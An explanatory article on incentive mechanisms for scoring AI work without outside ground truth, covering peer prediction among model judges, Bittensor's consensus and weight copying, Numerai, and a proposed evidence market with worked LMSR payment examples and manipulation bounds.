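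Without the flat fee, a judge could influence the forecast that determines its pay, because later judges read its report and update on it. It would also have a reason to exaggerate, because two matching forecasts of 0.9 score better than two matching forecasts of 0.5, so it would gain if the market ended near certainty. Hiding its report from the judge that settles the market would create a different bias, towards the prior belief the two judges share.

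Srinivasan and colleagues show that this influence fades as more judges with independent information join. Once enough have joined, the last forecast draws on so much information that a judge's best prediction of it is the judge's own belief. If each judge finds "pass" or "fail" and is right 80% of the time, the researchers' formula guarantees honesty when at least six more judges follow.

Finer distinctions require many more judges. Suppose a judge can make two kinds of favourable finding, one 4.1 times as likely for a correct patch as for a wrong one and the other 3.9 times as likely. Reporting one as the other barely changes the judge's score, so the formula now requires 53 further judges. An operator can use fewer if it accepts that judges may gain a little by slightly misreporting their forecasts.

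Random stopping keeps the final judges honest, because no judge can predict that it will be among the last. To score about 20 judges on average with *k* = 6, the operator sets α to 1/26. Each judge then has a 79% chance of being followed by at least six others, and so of being scored. Twenty-six judges are a lot for one patch, but a team might pay for them when it chooses a coding agent for the year.

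The main theorem states that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium when each judge also believes that the earlier ones were honest. If every judge repeats the same forecast, no forecast improves on another and all the scored payments are zero. This makes lazy agreement less attractive than under the 2005 rule. However, the model leaves out the cost of investigating, so it doesn't establish that the payment for honest reporting would cover that cost. All the judges could also swap the meanings of "pass" and "fail", although Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible.

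The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The judges are risk-neutral and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and all of them know this.
- They start from the same prior beliefs.
- Different findings lead a judge to different forecasts, so later judges can work out what it found.
- Once the truth is fixed, one judge's finding carries no information about another's.
- Every finding is somewhat informative, but none is nearly conclusive.

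The fourth assumption is the hardest for language models to meet. With an error correlation of 0.56, any number of judges carries at most about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Adding copies of a model or closely related models would therefore not supply even the six independent findings of the simplest case. The third assumption also looks doubtful, because the agents in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* were poor at working backwards from one another's trades.

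An operator can rely less on these assumptions by placing judges it trusts at the end of the market, such as human engineers who review the whole record. Srinivasan and colleagues mention this option and also recommend averaging several final forecasts, since a single uninformed judge could otherwise distort everyone's pay. They tested none of these designs and call empirical tests the most important next step. Evidence markets settle on the submitted evidence rather than on a belief.

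### Judges with money on the answer

Peer prediction also assumes that judges care only about what it pays them. This assumption fails if they have bet on the question they are judging, or if their owner also sells the coding agent that wrote the patch.

Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, calculated what it costs to keep such judges honest. In their design, people trade contracts on a yes-or-no question, and a group of arbiters, who may hold contracts themselves, then votes on the answer. Each contract pays $1 multiplied by the fraction of arbiters who vote "yes", so one vote among five moves its value by $0.20. If the contract instead paid either $1 or nothing depending on the vote, a single arbiter could sometimes move its value by the full dollar.

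The arbiters earn money for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague, and they earn more for agreeing on the less expected answer. Let δ be the difference that an arbiter's own finding makes to the probability that a colleague votes "yes". If *k* is the constant that scales the payments, an arbiter that lies loses *k*δ/2 on average. An arbiter with *n* contracts can gain *n*/*m* by lying, where *m* is the number of arbiters. Honesty is therefore its best reply to honest colleagues exactly when

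*k* ≥ 2*n* / (*m*δ).

For the two code judges above, δ is 0.78 − 0.62, or about 0.17. If there are five such arbiters and any of them may hold 100 contracts, the operator needs a *k* of about 238. It then pays the five a total of $290 on average to prevent a lie that would earn one of them $20. If the question were so clear that arbiters always agreed, δ would be 1 and the total would be $100. Adding arbiters doesn't reduce the maximum total, because each vote matters less but there are more votes to pay for.

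Freeman and colleagues raise the money through a trading fee. If no trader risks more than a thousandth of all the money at risk, and the question is perfectly clear, a fee between 4% and 5% is enough even if traders can buy at the worst possible moments. With the code judges' δ, the same formula gives a fee of about 12%. If each trader trades only once and the question is clear, a fee below 5% is enough even if traders each contribute up to 2% of the money.

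These results require a limit on how much any arbiter can bet. Freeman and colleagues suggest choosing the arbiters after trading closes, so that nobody can buy contracts in a market they know they will judge. Even then, the arbiters might all settle on one uninformative answer that pays them more than answering honestly.

In an evidence market, traders who verified one another's evidence would have a further conflict of interest. Hossain and colleagues point out that a trader with an existing bet would approve only evidence that supports that bet. A trader planning to trade later would reject all evidence, because accepted evidence reduces the money available for later trades. They conclude that paying such verifiers to be honest would cost too much. Instead, they propose that a language model decide which evidence to accept, and that traders can dispute its decisions by staking money.

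### Bittensor and Numerai

Bittensor already pays large numbers of judges without an outside outcome to check them against. This blockchain network is divided into subnets, each a marketplace for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts. Miners do the work, and validators score it. The network creates new amounts of its token, TAO, and divides them according to the scores. Validators hold TAO as stake, partly their own and partly from people who back them for a share of the earnings. Validators with more stake have more influence.

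The scores that validators give to miners are called weights. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the network sets a benchmark for each miner, which is the highest weight that validators with at least a fraction κ of the stake support. It then cuts every weight above the benchmark down to it. Suppose κ is one half, and three validators rate the same miner:

| | Share of stake | Weight given | Weight after clipping |
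|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Validator 2 | 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Validator 3 | 25% | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Only 25% of the stake supports a weight of 0.8, but 60% supports at least 0.3, so the benchmark is 0.3. The miner's stake-weighted rating falls from 0.385 to 0.26, and its earnings depend on how this rating compares with other miners' ratings. Validators earn through "bonds" with the miners they rated. These bonds build up gradually and shrink when a validator departs from the consensus.

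Clipping prevents a minority of validators from inflating the earnings of allied miners. Bittensor acknowledges that this works only while honest validators hold a majority of the stake. Clipping also treats validator 3 the same whether that validator is colluding with the miner or is the only one to notice that the miner's work is excellent.

Under this rule, a validator can earn with less work by copying the others' latest weights, which are public, than by testing miners. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* calls this free-riding. A copier may even match the consensus better than an honest validator, whose own tests contain some random error. Taostats' *Weight Copying*, a guide from a site that tracks the network, adds that copying is especially tempting for newcomers, because miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake, but a validator needs good results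 to attract stake.

Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that the weights must be public so that everyone can verify the payments. To hinder copying, validators submit encrypted weights, which the network reveals and uses only several rounds later, so a copier has only old scores to work from. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the launch of this version to December 2024. The delay helps only if the ranking of miners changes in the meantime. It also doesn't stop validators from running the same low-effort test and agreeing without seeing each other's weights.

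Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how the network distributed its rewards, using data on 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. They work at FLock.io, which develops its own decentralised AI platform. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held most of the stake, so a small group could have set the consensus. Concentration was lower in larger and older subnets.

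Rewards followed stake more closely than performance. Among validators, the correlation of reward with stake was mostly between 0.80 and 0.95, compared with about 0.50 for performance. Among miners, it was 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and 0.10 to 0.30 for performance. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards quality too weakly and propose capping the stake that counts and tying rewards more closely to performance.

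The study's measure of performance, however, depends on the consensus. A validator scores well if its weights are close to those of the other validators, and a miner scores well if validators agree about it. The study therefore cannot show whether the best-paid miners did the best work. Its data also end just before a February 2025 upgrade that changed how the network divides rewards among subnets, so the figures may no longer hold.

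The hedge fund Numerai uses stakes in a similar way but settles them against actual outcomes. Outside data scientists send it forecasts of how stocks will perform relative to one another and stake its token, NMR, on them. The fund combines the forecasts, weighting each by its stake. Weeks later, it scores them against actual stock returns and increases or reduces each stake based on the score. Unlike Bittensor validators, who all get paid even when they share a mistake, a Numerai participant who copies the crowd loses money when the crowd is wrong.

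Stock returns provide an automatic test of forecasts, but most AI work has no such test. A Bittensor subnet could still gain some of Numerai's protection by mixing in tasks whose answers its owner knows, without revealing which they are, and paying validators by their accuracy on those tasks. The validators would then have to trust the owner's answers, and Bittensor set out to avoid that kind of central authority.

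## A market that pays for evidence as well as beliefs

The team can tell from judge C's forecast of 0.3 and large stake that C expects the patch to fail, but not that the program crashed on an empty file, which an engineer would need to know to fix the patch. Prediction markets have the same problem, because a price summarises what traders believe but not why they believe it. Hossain and colleagues designed the evidence market to collect these reasons and, like peer prediction, to handle the many questions about quality that have no outside answer.

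Gensyn, the company where two of the paper's four authors work, illustrates the idea in its post *Markets That Explain Themselves*. The example is a market on whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing indemnification clauses in contracts. A litigator submits a clause that GPT-5 misreads and Claude reads correctly, and the market pays her for it even though she never bets on either model. A trader who expects Claude to win can buy shares, as in any prediction market. After the market closes, anyone can reuse the clauses as a test set if the operator publishes them.

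### Paying for explanations

An earlier design also pays for reasons but does not let people bet without giving them. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, have experts report one after another to a supervisor, who updates a forecast after each report. An expert earns

*a* × [ln(supervisor's new probability) − ln(supervisor's previous probability)],

where both probabilities are for the outcome that eventually occurs and *a* sets the scale of the payments.

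Explanations help in this model because experts' information overlaps. If any two experts share half of their information and report only numbers, five of them are worth 1.67 independent experts, by the same formula as for judges with correlated errors. If they also give explanations, each expert can see what the others have already counted, and the five are worth between 1.94 and 3 independent experts. The figure is 3 when all five share the same half.

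An expert still has no reason to write an explanation if the supervisor will believe a number without one. The supervisor therefore commits to ignoring any report that lacks an explanation, and the payments have to cover the cost of writing it. An expert that expects to move the supervisor's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 expects to earn 0.082 × *a*, so if the explanation costs $5 to write, *a* has to be at least 61.

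Under these conditions honest reporting is an equilibrium, but the incentive to explain honestly is weak because an expert earns the same from any explanation that leads the supervisor to the same forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, which are less accurate if an explanation is misleading.

Hossain and colleagues drop the requirement to explain. Their traders can submit a forecast, evidence or both, which suits a trader who draws a new conclusion from evidence that is already public. Their claim that no earlier work addressed both gaps at once is slightly too strong, because *Tell Me Why* sketches a version that pays for explanations without knowing the outcome. But that version settles on the last forecast and has no formal proof.

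### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The evidence market modifies the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. Suppose the team wants to know which of two coding agents, A or B, is better at its kind of work, and an independent test at the end of the quarter will decide. The market opens with a forecast of 0.5 for agent A. Traders arrive one at a time, and each can replace the current forecast with its own. After the test, a trader receives

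β × (ln *q* − ln *p*),

where *q* is the probability that its forecast gave to the actual winner and *p* is the probability that the previous forecast gave. The liquidity parameter β sets how much money a given change in the forecast can win or lose. With β = 100 and two traders, the payments are:

| | Forecast for agent A | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening forecast | 0.5 | | |
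| First trader | 0.7 | +33.65 | −51.08 |
| Second trader | 0.6 | −15.42 | +28.77 |
| Total from the operator | | +18.23 | −22.31 |

A trader cannot change the previous forecast's score, so it does best by maximising its own expected logarithmic score, which it does by reporting its true belief. If the first trader believes the probability is 0.7, it expects to gain 0.7 × 33.65 − 0.3 × 51.08 = 8.23.

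The first trader's *q* is the second trader's *p*, so the intermediate forecasts cancel out of the total. The operator pays only for the improvement from the opening forecast to the last one. Its maximum loss is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, however many traders take part, and occurs when the last forecast gives the winner a probability of 1. With *n* possible outcomes and an even opening forecast, the maximum loss is β ln *n*.

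### How evidence changes the payment

In an evidence market, β falls as good evidence accumulates. A gatekeeper, which is a language model in the proposed design, decides whether to admit each item and how much quality it adds. Suppose a trader's evidence lowers β by *x*. The trader's own forecast then counts at the new, lower β, while the previous forecast still counts at the old one:

payment = (β − *x*) ln *q* − β ln *p*.

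Separating the terms with β from the term with *x* gives

payment = β (ln *q* − ln *p*) + *x* (−ln *q*).

The first term is the ordinary LMSR payment. The second is never negative, because the logarithm of a probability is zero or less. To find what an honest trader expects, let *q* and *p* now stand for the new and previous probabilities that agent A wins, and average the payment over both outcomes:

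- The belief part is β × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new forecast lies from the old one.
- The evidence part is *x* × [−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)]. This bracket is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0.693 for an even forecast and zero for a certain one.

If the first trader raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and also submits evidence that lowers β from 100 to 90, it gains 37.21 if A wins and loses 39.04 if B wins. It expects to gain 14.34, of which 8.23 is the belief part and 6.11 the evidence part. The total would be the same if the trader submitted the evidence first and then changed the forecast.

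Traders still do best by forecasting honestly, because lowering β only rescales their own score. The operator's maximum loss stays at 69.3, because payments for evidence and forecasts come from the same budget. If a trader lowers β to 90 while the forecast is 0.5, the operator pays 6.93 for the evidence and can lose at most 62.4 to later traders.

Hossain and colleagues prove that when an outside event settles the bet, a trader also does best by submitting all its evidence, whatever other traders do. If the evidence itself settles the bet, this holds only approximately, because a trader can influence the result by withholding evidence.

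But a trader with decisive evidence can have very little incentive to share it. Suppose a trader finds a test that leaves it 99% sure that A will win, and the market is at 0.5. The trader expects to earn 63.7 from its forecast alone. Submitting the test adds 0.56 if the test lowers β by 10, and 2.80 if it lowers β by 50. A trader that is completely certain expects nothing extra for submitting the test. The proof assumes that evidence is free, so even a small gain is enough to make a trader submit it. If writing up the test costs more than the gain, the trader will bet without sharing the test, and the team will again see the price but not the reason for it.

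### Submitting evidence without betting

A trader that wants no risk can leave the forecast as it is and submit only evidence. Its payment is then −*x* ln *p*, with *p* again the probability that the unchanged forecast gives to the actual winner. For evidence that lowers β from 100 to 90, the payments are:

| Forecast for the favourite | If the favourite wins | If it loses | Expected, if the forecast is right |
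|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| 0.7 | 3.57 | 12.04 | 6.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 23.03 | 3.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 46.05 | 0.56 |

At an even market the trader earns 6.93 whichever side wins. When the favourite is priced at 0.9, the trader still cannot lose money, but it earns 22 times as much if the favourite loses as if it wins. A litigator in this position would have a financial interest in the underdog winning, without having asked for one.

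The last column shows that evidence is worth most when the market's forecast is least certain. An operator would usually want this, since another test case adds little once everyone agrees for good reason. But a confident forecast may be wrong. If evidence convinces a trader that the 0.9 favourite has only a 0.3 chance, the trader expects 109 from submitting the evidence and moving the forecast to 0.3, but only 16.4 from submitting the evidence alone. The design therefore gives most of the reward for overturning a mistaken consensus to traders willing to bet against it.

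### Whether it pays to wait

A trader that also forecasts usually doesn't benefit from holding evidence back until the market becomes less certain, even if evidence earns more in an uncertain market. The part of its payment for evidence depends on the trader's own uncertainty. New information may sometimes make a rational trader less sure, but on average it makes the trader more sure, so the expected payment for evidence shrinks with time. Someone else may also submit the same item first, and a duplicate earns nothing.

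The operator's choice of curve also determines whether early or late evidence earns more. If β starts at 100 and each unit of quality lowers it by a tenth of its current value, the first unit lowers it by 10 and the tenth by only 3.9, so early evidence earns more. If β instead equals 100 minus the square of the total quality, the first unit lowers it by 1 and the tenth by 19, so every trader would want the others to go first. Hossain and colleagues require only that the curve fall, so both curves are allowed.

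A trader that can return to the market has a better reason to wait. Suppose its evidence makes it 90% sure of agent A, while the other traders put the probability at 0.5. Moving the forecast to 0.9 is worth an expected 36.8, and submitting the evidence is worth another 3.25 if it lowers β by 10. The evidence would probably convince the others, but if the trader withholds it, they may move the forecast back to 0.5, and the trader can repeat its bet for another expected 36.8. It can still submit the evidence just before the market closes. The plan fails if the others infer from the first bet that the trader knows something, or if a rival finds the same evidence.

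The proofs do not cover this strategy because each trader in the model arrives only once. An operator could reduce the problem by limiting each participant to one visit, but it would have to prevent people from returning under other names.

### Buying and selling shares

Under the rule as described so far, traders pay nothing until the outcome is known, and the operator then has to collect from the losers. Hossain and colleagues therefore translate the market into one where traders buy shares in advance. A share of A pays $1 if agent A wins and nothing otherwise. If the operator has sold *a* shares of A and *b* shares of B, the cost function is

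*C* = β ln(e^(*a*/β) + e^(*b*/β)),

and a buyer pays the amount by which its purchase raises *C*. The current price of a share of A, which serves as the market's forecast, is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)/β)).

When β is 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 buys 84.7 shares for $51.08. If A wins, the shares pay $84.73, for a profit of $33.65. If B wins, the trader loses the full $51.08. These are the first trader's payments in the earlier table.

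A lower β makes the price easier to move. With β = 10, the same shift takes 8.5 shares and costs $5.11. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) describes a general trade-off in which prices are unstable when liquidity is low and may converge slowly when it is high. Prices in an evidence market become less stable as the market collects evidence. Late in the market, someone who wants agent A to look good can push up its price for a few dollars, although correcting the price costs equally little.

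Evidence also changes the price before anyone trades on it. Suppose the operator has sold 50 more shares of A than of B. With β = 100, A's price is 0.62. If new evidence lowers β to 50, the price rises to 0.73, even if the evidence is a set of tests that agent A failed. This happens because the formula includes the quality of the evidence but not which side it supports, so a lower β always raises the price of whichever side has sold more shares.

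Traders who read the evidence have a reason to correct this. If they now believe A has a 0.55 chance, they can buy 40 shares of B for $14.23, which lowers A's price to 0.55 and gives them an expected profit of $3.76. The contributor can make this correction as part of its own trade, and should if it is risk-neutral. A litigator who refuses to bet will leave the wrong price in place until someone else acts, and in the meantime a team watching the price would see A's chances rise because A had failed some tests.

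After the evidence, the trader needs 40 shares of B to bring the price to its belief of 0.55. At the old β, moving the price there from 0.62 would have taken 30. The trader needs more shares now because the price first moved away from 0.55. Hossain and colleagues say that lowering β reduces the number of shares a trader needs to bring the price to its belief, which is true for many trades but not this one.

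A litigator who wants to avoid risk does better in the share version. If she submits evidence and buys nothing, she immediately receives the fall in *C*, whichever agent wins. With the price at 0.9 and β falling from 100 to 90, she receives $3.02 and the price rises to 0.92. Under the forecasting rule, she left the forecast at 0.9 and earned 1.05 or 23.03, depending on which agent won. To keep the price at 0.9 in the share version, she would have to buy 22 shares of the underdog, so leaving the forecast unchanged under the forecasting rule included a hidden bet on the underdog.

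### Why a round trip earns nothing extra

Since evidence predictably raises the price of the leading side, a contributor might try to buy shares of A, submit its evidence and sell the shares at the higher price. Take the market with 50 shares of A sold and evidence that lowers β from 100 to 50. Submitting the evidence alone earns $31.74. With a round trip of 10 shares, the contributor

- pays $6.34 for the shares,
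- receives $30.58 for the evidence,
- sells the shares for $7.50.

The total is again $31.74. The contributor makes $1.16 on the shares but loses $1.16 on the evidence, because its purchase made the market look more certain. The same holds for any sequence of trades, because the cost function makes a trader's total payment depend only on the number of shares sold and the value of β at the beginning and at the end. A trader therefore gains nothing by moving the price before it submits evidence.

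However, the guarantee covers a single trader's total, not how two traders divide it. Suppose an outsider learns that the evidence is coming and buys 100 shares of A for $72.73. The contributor then earns only $17.71 from the evidence, and the outsider sells the shares for $86.77. The outsider makes $14.03 at the contributor's expense without knowing anything about the agents.

Hossain and colleagues propose an order-processing scheme that would stop part of this. Anyone who trades while evidence is awaiting a decision eventually pays what they would have paid if the gatekeeper had already decided. An outsider could still profit by acting before the evidence enters the queue, for example after seeing the submission on its way to a public blockchain. Contributors could protect themselves by encrypting the evidence they submit, much as Bittensor validators encrypt their weights.

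### Who is building it, and what has been tested

The paper contains proofs but no experiment. Two of its authors work at Harvard and the other two at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in markets of this kind.

 

Gensyn opened Delphi, a platform where anyone can create a market, to the public in April 2026. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026), a market's creator earns 1.5% of the trading volume when the market settles.

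Delphi has not tested the new design. Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi* describes the first version, which used an ordinary LMSR and let users bet on which open AI model would win an evaluation. Gensyn (2025) planned for outside investors to fund the market maker and share its profits and losses. By May 2026 the company had replaced the LMSR with a betting pool that quotes prices continuously and pays winners only from the money in the pool. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that the company made the change because whoever funds an LMSR often loses money, and a platform can absorb those losses for a few selected markets but not for thousands. An evidence market needs the same kind of subsidy and tends to spend more of it, because it pays for evidence as well as forecasts. It therefore seems better suited to a sponsor that wants a particular question answered than to a platform where anyone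 can open a market.

No live or simulated test of an evidence market seems to have appeared since the paper came out in June 2026. Gensyn describes the design as unfinished and advises against using it when a question will soon resolve cheaply and without controversy, when the evidence can't be divided into separate checkable items, or when no judge can affordably tell real evidence from fabricated evidence.

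*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* describes the simulation closest to this design. Ten agents traded in an ordinary LMSR with two outcomes and β = 100, the same values as in the examples above. They traded in random order for three rounds per question and saw only the current price, so none could learn why another had bet. A test of the evidence market could start from this setup, let the agents submit test cases, and measure whether they still tend to be wrong on the same questions. It would also need a comparison with a simpler scheme, an ordinary LMSR plus a separate bounty for each test case, to find out whether linking the payments for bets and evidence produces better evidence. Gensyn objects that a flat bounty pays as much for a useless example as for a revealing one, but a sponsor could scale the bounty by the same quality score that lowers β.

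## Settling a market by the evidence submitted to it

In the examples so far, an independent test at the end of the quarter showed which of two coding agents was better. If nobody will run such a test, an evidence market can settle the bets using the test questions that traders have submitted. Hossain and colleagues call this endogenous resolution. Unlike a self-resolving market, which settles on a forecast, this market settles on items that anyone can inspect.

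### A lottery weighted by test results

Before trading starts, the operator chooses a number of items, *K*, and a temperature, τ. Each item is a question with its correct answer, and both agents attempt it. Once the market has admitted *K* items, the operator works out what share of them each agent answered correctly and draws the winner in a lottery. An agent's chance of winning is proportional to e^(share/τ), a rule known as a softmax. If *d* is agent A's share minus agent B's, A wins with probability

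1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/τ)).

If A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and B answers 60 correctly, *d* is 0.1. A wins 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but 52.5% of the time at a temperature of 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent with more correct answers almost always wins.

Traders therefore forecast the outcome of the lottery rather than which agent is better. A trader who knows that A will finish ten points ahead should still report 0.73 at a temperature of 0.1, even after the last question has been submitted. An operator can estimate the lead that traders expect from the forecast *p* as τ × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

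### Betting on a result that traders can change

Most people who bet on an election have little influence over it, but some markets attract participants who can affect the result. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who bets on a vote.

Traders do seem to use such influence when it pays. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies bets on Polymarket about whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. After these bets launched, large Bitcoin orders began to arrive in the last ten seconds before settlement, and the price partly reversed soon afterwards. Dai and colleagues attribute the manipulation to 821 of about 243,000 accounts, which made $8.2 million in the affected periods over two months. They identified these accounts by their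 profits, so they cannot be sure what each account's owner intended.

In August 2026 Polymarket switched to settling on the average price over the final 60 seconds, which cut the effect of pushing the price for ten seconds to a sixth. The accounts that Dai and colleagues flagged in the 79 days before the switch made $7.4 million in the affected periods, and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Accounts picked for their past profits would probably have earned less later even without the switch, but the unusual orders largely disappeared too.

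In an evidence market, a trader can influence the result by choosing which questions to submit. Take a market with *K* = 100, a temperature of 0.1, a liquidity parameter β of 100 and a current forecast of 0.5. A trader knows from experience that ordinary questions favour A by ten points, but it also holds five questions that only B can answer. If it keeps them back, other traders will fill the gap with ordinary questions. Its expected earnings, if the other questions turn out as it expects, are:

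| | Submits the five questions | Withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| A's final lead | 4.5 points | 10 points |
| A's chance of winning | 61% | 73% |
| Expected payment for the forecast | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| Expected payment for evidence that lowers β from 100 to 90 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Total | 9.2 | 11.1 |

The trader does better by hiding the questions. Submitting them would move the likely result closer to the market's forecast of 0.5, leaving less to earn from correcting that forecast. A trader that already owned 85 shares of A would gain another $10 by hiding the questions, although the paper's model excludes returning traders.

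### How the temperature limits one trader's influence

Hossain and colleagues prove that a high enough temperature makes withholding almost useless. Let *h* be the number of items a trader holds, divided by *K*. Withholding any of them can shift the trader's belief about the result by at most *h*/τ, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the outcomes' probabilities. With two agents, A's probability rises by as much as B's falls, so each can change by at most *h*/(2τ).

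For two agents, the proof takes four steps:

1. The market always waits for *K* items, so another item takes the place of each one withheld. A single replacement changes A's lead by at most 2/*K*, which happens when a question that only B answers gives way to one that only A answers.
2. Replacing everything the trader holds therefore changes the lead by at most 2*h*.
3. A small change in the lead changes A's probability *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)/τ times as much. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 1/4, the multiplier is at most 1/(4τ).
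4. Multiplying the two limits gives 2*h* × 1/(4τ) = *h*/(2τ).

The limit holds for every possible set of later questions, so it also holds for the trader's belief, which averages over them. In the example, the trader holds 5% of the items and the temperature is 0.1, so the limit is 25 percentage points. Withholding changed A's chance by 12 points.

To apply the theorem, an operator needs to know how many questions the largest holder has, but not what the questions will show. Hossain and colleagues call such a holder an "evidence whale". A whale can conceal its size by splitting its submissions among small accounts. Someone who submits 0.1% of the items from each of 50 accounts has the influence of a 5% holder.

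### What the protection costs

To turn the limit on beliefs into a limit on profits, Hossain and colleagues derive a temperature that is always high enough. In a market with *n* possible outcomes, no trader can gain more than ε by withholding if

τ ≥ β × *h* × [3(ln *n* + 1/τ) + 2] / ε.

The temperature appears on both sides, so the operator has to solve for it. The table gives the temperature for two agents, β = 100 and a maximum gain of 1 unit of money. In a clean sweep, one agent answers every question and the other answers none.

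| Largest holder's share of the items | Temperature required | Clean sweep wins | Ten-point lead wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 51% | 50.1% |
| 0.14% | 1.0 | 73% | 52.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 78% | 53% |
| 0.003% | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 73% |

If someone holds 5% of the questions, the lottery's odds stay close to 50/50 even after the most one-sided result possible. For a ten-point lead to win 95% of the time, the temperature would have to be about 0.034. The formula allows a temperature that low only if nobody holds more than one question in about 270,000.

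This worst-case bound is loose. At a temperature of 21, every honest forecast lies between 0.488 and 0.512. A trader who moved the forecast from one end of that range to the other would expect to earn 0.11 units. The formula allows for a gain of 1 unit, which is far more than forecasting can earn in this market.

For two agents, a closer calculation gives a milder requirement. If forecasts are honest, the logarithm of their odds always lies between −1/τ and 1/τ. It follows that a small change in a trader's belief changes its expected payment by at most 2β/τ times as much. Multiplying this by the largest possible change in belief, *h*/(2τ), limits the gain from withholding to

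β × *h* / τ².

If the largest holder has 5%, the temperature now needs to be only 2.2, and a clean sweep wins 61% of the time. If the largest holder has 0.1%, the temperature can fall to 0.32, and a clean sweep wins 96% of the time. This calculation still ignores the payment that a trader loses by hiding evidence. In the example with five hidden questions, that payment makes it better to submit them at any temperature above about 0.12.

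So an operator could probably use a much lower temperature than the paper's formula suggests. Close contests would still be a problem, because under the milder requirement a ten-point lead wins only 51% of the time with a 5% holder and 58% with a 0.1% holder.

The trade-off is familiar from research on privacy. The lottery has the same form as the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar proposed in 2007 and which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Pai and Roth (2013) explain in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* that such a limit makes honesty approximately optimal, but also makes every other report approximately optimal, because nobody can gain or lose much by changing their report.

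The separate payment for evidence solves part of this problem by giving traders a reason to submit questions that barely affect the lottery. At a temperature of 21, however, the operator pays about 0.69 for each unit by which evidence lowers β and almost nothing for a better forecast, so the market becomes a bounty scheme that scales rewards by quality.

### Reading the answer from the questions

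Hossain and colleagues reply that the operator doesn't have to act on the lottery's result. If A answered 70 questions and B answered 60, the team can adopt A even when the lottery picks B and pays the people who bet on B. Gensyn describes the lottery as "only the payout engine" and says the answer comes directly from the evidence.

This reply holds for the answer but not for the forecast. Suppose the market stands at 0.5, with β = 100, and a trader is certain that A will finish ten points ahead. If the agent with more correct answers always won, the trader could expect to earn up to 69 units. With the lottery, the trader can expect at most 11 units at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1. Gensyn's claim that the lottery does not change participants' expected payoff therefore cannot be true for well-informed traders, and a team cannot expect them to do much research for 0.12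 units.

The temperature also does not protect the reading itself from manipulation. If the two agents are tied, one extra question that only A answers puts A ahead. A company that sells agent A may care more about the published scores than about the bets, so making the lottery less sensitive to the scores would not discourage the company from skewing them.

The reply works only if the submitted questions represent the team's work. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only the choice between submitting all the evidence a trader holds and submitting part of it. Hossain and colleagues assume that traders already have their evidence, and they list the cost of acquiring it as an open question. In practice, a trader can look for evidence and choose where to look.

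### Looking for favourable questions

Suppose the two agents are equally good at the team's work, but A is better with very large files and B with unfamiliar programming languages. A trader who backs A writes 30 questions about large files, each of which only A answers. Other traders contribute 170 questions that favour neither agent, which completes a market with *K* = 200.

Agent A now leads by 15 points. At a temperature of 0.1, it wins 82% of the time. A trader who arrived when the forecast was 0.5 expects to earn 22 units from its own forecast, plus the payment for its evidence. All 30 questions are genuine and have correct answers, and the trader has submitted everything it holds, so it has followed the theorem's recommendation exactly.

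A higher temperature reduces the profit from this kind of search. At a temperature of 1, A wins only 54% of the time and the forecast earns 0.3 units. But the theorem's limit depends on how many items the trader holds, and a trader who can search easily can hold as many as they want. A team that ignores the lottery and reads the scores would still conclude that A is better.

Backers of B can search as well, which helps if both sides try equally hard. Suppose A is the better agent, and 15% of the team's tasks are ones that only A can do while 5% are ones that only B can do. If each side tries the same number of tasks and submits only those that favour its agent, the market receives three tasks that favour A for every one that favours B. A still wins, but by 50 percentage points instead of 10. B's backers can reverse the result by trying more than three times as many tasks as A's backers. The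 payment for evidence gives them some reason to submit unfavourable tasks too, but a company with a product to sell can afford to forgo it.

Courts face a similar problem because lawyers present the evidence that helps their side. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) analyses such situations and assumes a sceptical audience, which knows that the speaker may have left out unfavourable facts. An engineer who saw 30 questions about large files might also become suspicious, but the settlement formula does not discount questions that may have been chosen to favour one side.

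### What the discriminative score rewards

The operator also influences which questions traders look for, through the quality score that determines how far an item lowers β. For comparisons of AI models, Hossain and colleagues suggest a discriminative score, which is the number of models that fail a question divided by the number that solve it. If no model solves the question, the score is zero.

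With ten models, the score is 9 for a question that only one solves, 1 for a question that five solve, and 0 for a question that all ten solve. The payment depends on the curve for β. If β starts at 100 and falls by 1% with each point of quality, and the forecast gives all ten models the same chance, a question that only one model solves earns 19.9 units, a question that five solve earns 2.3, and a question that nine solve earns 0.26.

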